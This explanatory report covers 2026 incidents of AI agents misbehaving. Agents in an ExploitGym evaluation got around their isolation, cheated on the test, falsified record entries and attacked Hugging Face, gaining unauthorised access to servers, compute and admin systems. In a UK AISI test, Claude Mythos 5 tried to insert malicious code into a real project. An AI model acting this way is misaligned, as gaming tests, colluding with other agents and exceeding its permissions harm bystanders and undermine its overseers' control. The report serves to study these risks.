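Gemini made the opposite mistake in a game with a deadline. It predicted that its "95% nuclear superiority" would keep GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons, partly because GPT-5.2 had often failed to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign on the final turn and won. In other games too, Gemini had identified earlier signs of danger in GPT-5.2's behaviour but still predicted restraint. A side with a large lead can therefore be wrong to expect that lead to deter a desperate opponent.

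### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

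OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They got into its servers and accessed some private records.

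ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the trouble began when agents given such targets looked for ways to cheat. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, they found a universal cheat in four hours. But the agents thought an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not running that check, so they could have had perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, they spent days trying to get past the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that check.

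METR looked at the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
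| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. Still, the overall pattern matches the messages, which were mostly about cheating on the test until the attack on Hugging Face became the main topic.

### How the agents worked together

A few agents became coordinators and assigned work to the others. One coordinator had received its notes from an earlier agent with the same task, which was running low on resources and passed them on so that its research could continue. Agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of success, because the results would help the rest. When some hesitated, others pressured them. One agent decided to go ahead after reasoning that its own task was probably hopeless.

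The agents bargained very little, and most simply shared what they had found. METR found only a few explicit exchanges of favours and did not notice agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

This is an example of the coordination that Carlsmith worries about. Coordination was probably easier because about 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the same reason, the 700 attackers' decisions were not independent of one another. One researcher also told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain situations. AIs from rival companies might not have cooperated so readily.

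The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A third asked the group for permission to email a researcher and request access to some data, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person. Such concerns rarely stopped the agents, however. METR found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

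### Harm without a plan to take over

None of these agents had any prospect of dominating the world, and METR's evidence doesn't suggest that any of them was trying to. They were mostly trying to pass a test. The attack still counts against the idea that AIs will cause no serious trouble until they are strong enough to win outright.

An agent with an impossible task could expect no reward from honest work, so cheating was worth trying even if it was unlikely to succeed. If the agent could have earned full marks by showing that the target was unbreakable, it might have had much less reason to cheat. Redwood Research's idea of satisfying those AI preferences that are easy to satisfy would apply well here, since a developer gives up almost nothing by awarding a passing score.

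It is more worrying that the agents gathered so much power in pursuit of a goal as small as a test score. By July 13 they had broken into Hugging Face, taken over computing space that a customer was renting from another company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. As one would expect from Omohundro's argument, even this goal gave them reasons to acquire resources.

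It is hard to know how far the agents would have gone. Many of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running by early on July 12. METR thinks some outside process probably shut them down, but could not identify it. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

The agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded several questions that matter for judging the risk of takeover: whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how their training had produced this behaviour, and what happened when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

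METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the records. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of those records. The falsifications METR found were small and easy to spot, and seemed to be practice for fooling the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, but it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed or played down stronger ones, and a secret plan would have been the hardest thing for this method to find.

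One of the investigators was more alarmed, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one people will get in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The attack could be a warning even though the agents' aims were modest. If hundreds of agents could organise themselves within days to cheat on a test, agents with more ambitious goals might be able to do the same.

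### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

AI agents also attacked real targets that month in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Constellation Research quotes the institute's account in *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

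Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The developer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and the institute found no real-world harm.

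The test shows that a single agent working on an ordinary challenge might attack a bystander. Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the agent in this case seems to have been trying to complete its task, and nothing in the institute's account suggests that it was seeking lasting power. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of the runs, but that figure covers seven models, so it is not the rate for Mythos 5. It also doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would attack anyone in ordinary use, where conditions are different. Anthropic offers the model only by invitation, mainly for defensive security work.

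A model might attack a real target because it thinks the target is imaginary. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which Claude reached real systems during tests. In all four, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Those incidents are therefore poor evidence that Claude would knowingly harm a stranger.

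In the British test, by contrast, the institute had given the models internet access on purpose. Even so, Mythos 5 may not have known that its targets were real, and Anthropic said it planned to assess the records of that test as well. A model's beliefs could also distort the results in the opposite direction, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would if it believed the situation was real.
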